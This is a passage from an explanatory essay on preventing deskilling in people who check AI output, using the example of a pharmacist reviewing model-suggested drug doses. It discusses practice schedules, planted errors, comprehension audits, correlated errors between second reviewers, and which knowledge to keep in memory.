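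The US aviation regulator's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on real flights, at least periodically for the entire departure and arrival, but does not require it. It also suggests switching off different combinations of aids, including the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Pilots then have to do some of the thinking themselves, which may be more useful to practise than steering if hand-eye skills last anyway.

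*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to systems that divide work between people and AI agents. Such a system would occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, purely to maintain their skills. Experts would explain their judgements in writing or list ways a decision could go wrong. Trainees would get tasks at the edge of their ability, along with templates and other help that the AI withdraws as they improve. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without such measures, people may still be able to delegate a task but not to judge the result accurately.

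They haven't tested the proposal, and much depends on which tasks people get. A system that gives people the easy cases, because mistakes there do little harm, will have them practice the skills they are least likely to forget. Unaided work is also slower, and sometimes worse. A pharmacy could avoid the risk to patients by having staff practice on last month's cases, for which someone has already confirmed the right doses. Staff would immediately see what they had missed, and Bainbridge thought this kind of feedback was essential to learning.

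### Finding out what people still know

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a model's output to see whether the person checking it notices. A missed error could prompt a break, a change of task or more training. Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how often the checker catches mistakes, as long as the errors include omissions as well as wrong doses. It also gives people practice at finding mistakes that a good model rarely makes.

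A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If a pharmacist catches 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be between 44 and 97 percent. Catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to between 66 and 90 percent. The pharmacy must also remove every planted error before it reaches a patient. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well without getting better at oversight.

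*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a different test for companies whose AI systems write much of their code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, studies it and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to produce their answers. For each important aspect, at least one of them must show adequate understanding. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field as a whole doesn't know.

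If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has made good the gap. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release anything. Individuals face no discipline, which should make them less inclined to bluff. The number of audits a company needs depends on how common the problem is. If a share *f* of projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one of them is:

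$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failing project, but the same chance requires 90 audits if only 5 percent would fail.

Nobody has piloted these audits. They require auditors who know the subject about as well as the people they question and who have access to the company for months. The proposal cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might lead even people who are never audited to check more.

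In a pharmacy, a senior colleague could audit the checker by asking why last Tuesday's patient got each dose, and why eight of the twelve drugs stayed the same. Article 14 wouldn't clearly require even this, since most of the knowledge it lists is about the AI system. An audit can reveal lost knowledge and give an employer a reason to act, but it can't restore that knowledge. It also partly tests how well people explain themselves, and some people can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong dose. Planting errors to see whether the checker catches them would be a useful complement.

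Several other remedies on Mitchell and colleagues' list have little to do with knowledge. They include enforced breaks, shorter shifts, an end to output targets, and a rule that whoever checks the work mustn't benefit from approving it. These could have helped the software company whose reviewers approved changes without comment, because those reviewers were mainly short of time. But a pharmacist who never learned which drugs the kidneys clear would still miss the fifth drug, even when well rested.

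### A second reviewer

When one person lacks the knowledge, another may have it. How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss:

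$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose a model gets 50 answers wrong, and the pharmacist misses 20 percent of them.

| Second reviewer | Wrong answers that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Misses 20 percent, independently | 2 |
| Misses 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.4 | about 5 |
| Misses exactly the same errors as the pharmacist | 10 |
| Misses 40 percent, independently | 4 |

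The last row shows that a reviewer who misses twice as many errors as another can be more useful if the other thinks like the pharmacist.

The correlation of 0.4 is realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

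$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent, but the comparison favours people because the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators was counted as correct.

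*SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same when 21 model set-ups checked shopping data: together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, against 33 percent by chance. Even adding a different kind of automated judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically to make decisions.

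The usual advice is to choose a second model from another developer. This does lower the correlation between the models' errors, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. By one method, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. By another method, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 percent, so mixing families did not help. In their data, the accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as the overlap between the models' errors.

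Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that requires no knowledge of the subject. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A pharmacist could ask in separate chats whether a drug needs a lower dose and whether the usual dose is safe. This check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It can't expose models whose wrong answers are consistent with each other, and a busy person is most likely to believe those models.

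A human reviewer should be more independent than another model, but only if the review is set up well. Two pharmacists who start from the model's list may both miss a drug it left out, so the second should work from the patient's notes without seeing the model's answer or the first pharmacist's decision. People in different roles also notice different things. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance over time.

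A second person's review can catch mistakes caused by gaps in knowledge as well as lapses of attention, but it takes nearly as much skilled time as the first check. It can also weaken the first check if each pharmacist assumes the other will be careful. Most pharmacies could do a full second review only for the riskiest drugs, and someone has to know which drugs those are.

### What to keep in memory

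None of these arrangements lets a person forget everything. Most of them replace details once the pharmacist has a reason to look, but something has to supply the reason. This suggests leaving exact doses to the handbook and keeping four kinds of knowledge in memory:

- **Concepts**, such as why weak kidneys let some drugs build up in the blood, and which groups of drugs this affects.
- **Typical magnitudes**, meaning the usual range of doses for each common drug.
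- **Common failure patterns**, such as an adult dose for a child, a daily total given as a single dose, or a list that stops too early.
- **Things to consider** for every patient, including age, weight, kidney function, other drugs and recent loss of fluid.

Some experimental evidence supports this division. People who expected to have a word list remembered its theme much better than its details, so they relied on the store mainly for what it holds well. In the example of the twelve drugs, remembering which ones the kidneys clear cut the look-ups from twelve to six. The list of things to consider could go on a printed card, along with the model's known weaknesses, which a pharmacy would have to revise with each new version. Magnitudes need to be remembered, because their whole use is to make someone stop at a number they weren't planning to check.

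The main objection is that people may be able to learn such knowledge only by working with the details. Trainees get a feel for normal doses by working out hundreds of them and seeing which ones a senior colleague sends back, not from a lecture about magnitudes. Bainbridge held the same view of plant operators. Tomašev and colleagues observe that in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which employers are likely to give to AI first. On this view, a trainee who leaves the details to the model won't learn the concepts either.

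In *Designing Against Deskilling*, students who asked for full answers 10 percentage points more often had 32 percent lower odds of getting a test problem right, although weaker students may have asked for them more. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who let the assistant do the coding also did badly on questions about concepts. Remembering the gist without the details can also mislead people. Those who had relied on a word list often "remembered" a fitting word that was never on it. A pharmacist with only a general sense of a drug might similarly feel sure of a plausible but wrong dose.

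But keeping knowledge may take less work than building it. A pharmacist who calculated doses by hand for years could forget the exact figures and still have a sense of what is normal. The senior patent lawyers' results are consistent with this, since after three months with AI they were better at correcting a flawed application than colleagues who had worked without it. Using a model also doesn't rule out learning the details, because people can rely on an aid and still remember the material if they mean to learn it.

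The pilots' experience is a reason not to take this reply too far. They had learned to navigate without a map display and lost some of that ability when they stopped doing it. So even an experienced pharmacist probably needs to work out some doses by hand from time to time, although no study has established how many. Nobody has tested whether people who learned only the concepts and magnitudes catch as many of a model's errors as people who also worked through the details. Until someone does, it is safer to have trainees calculate doses themselves before they get the model, even though this saves the pharmacy less time.
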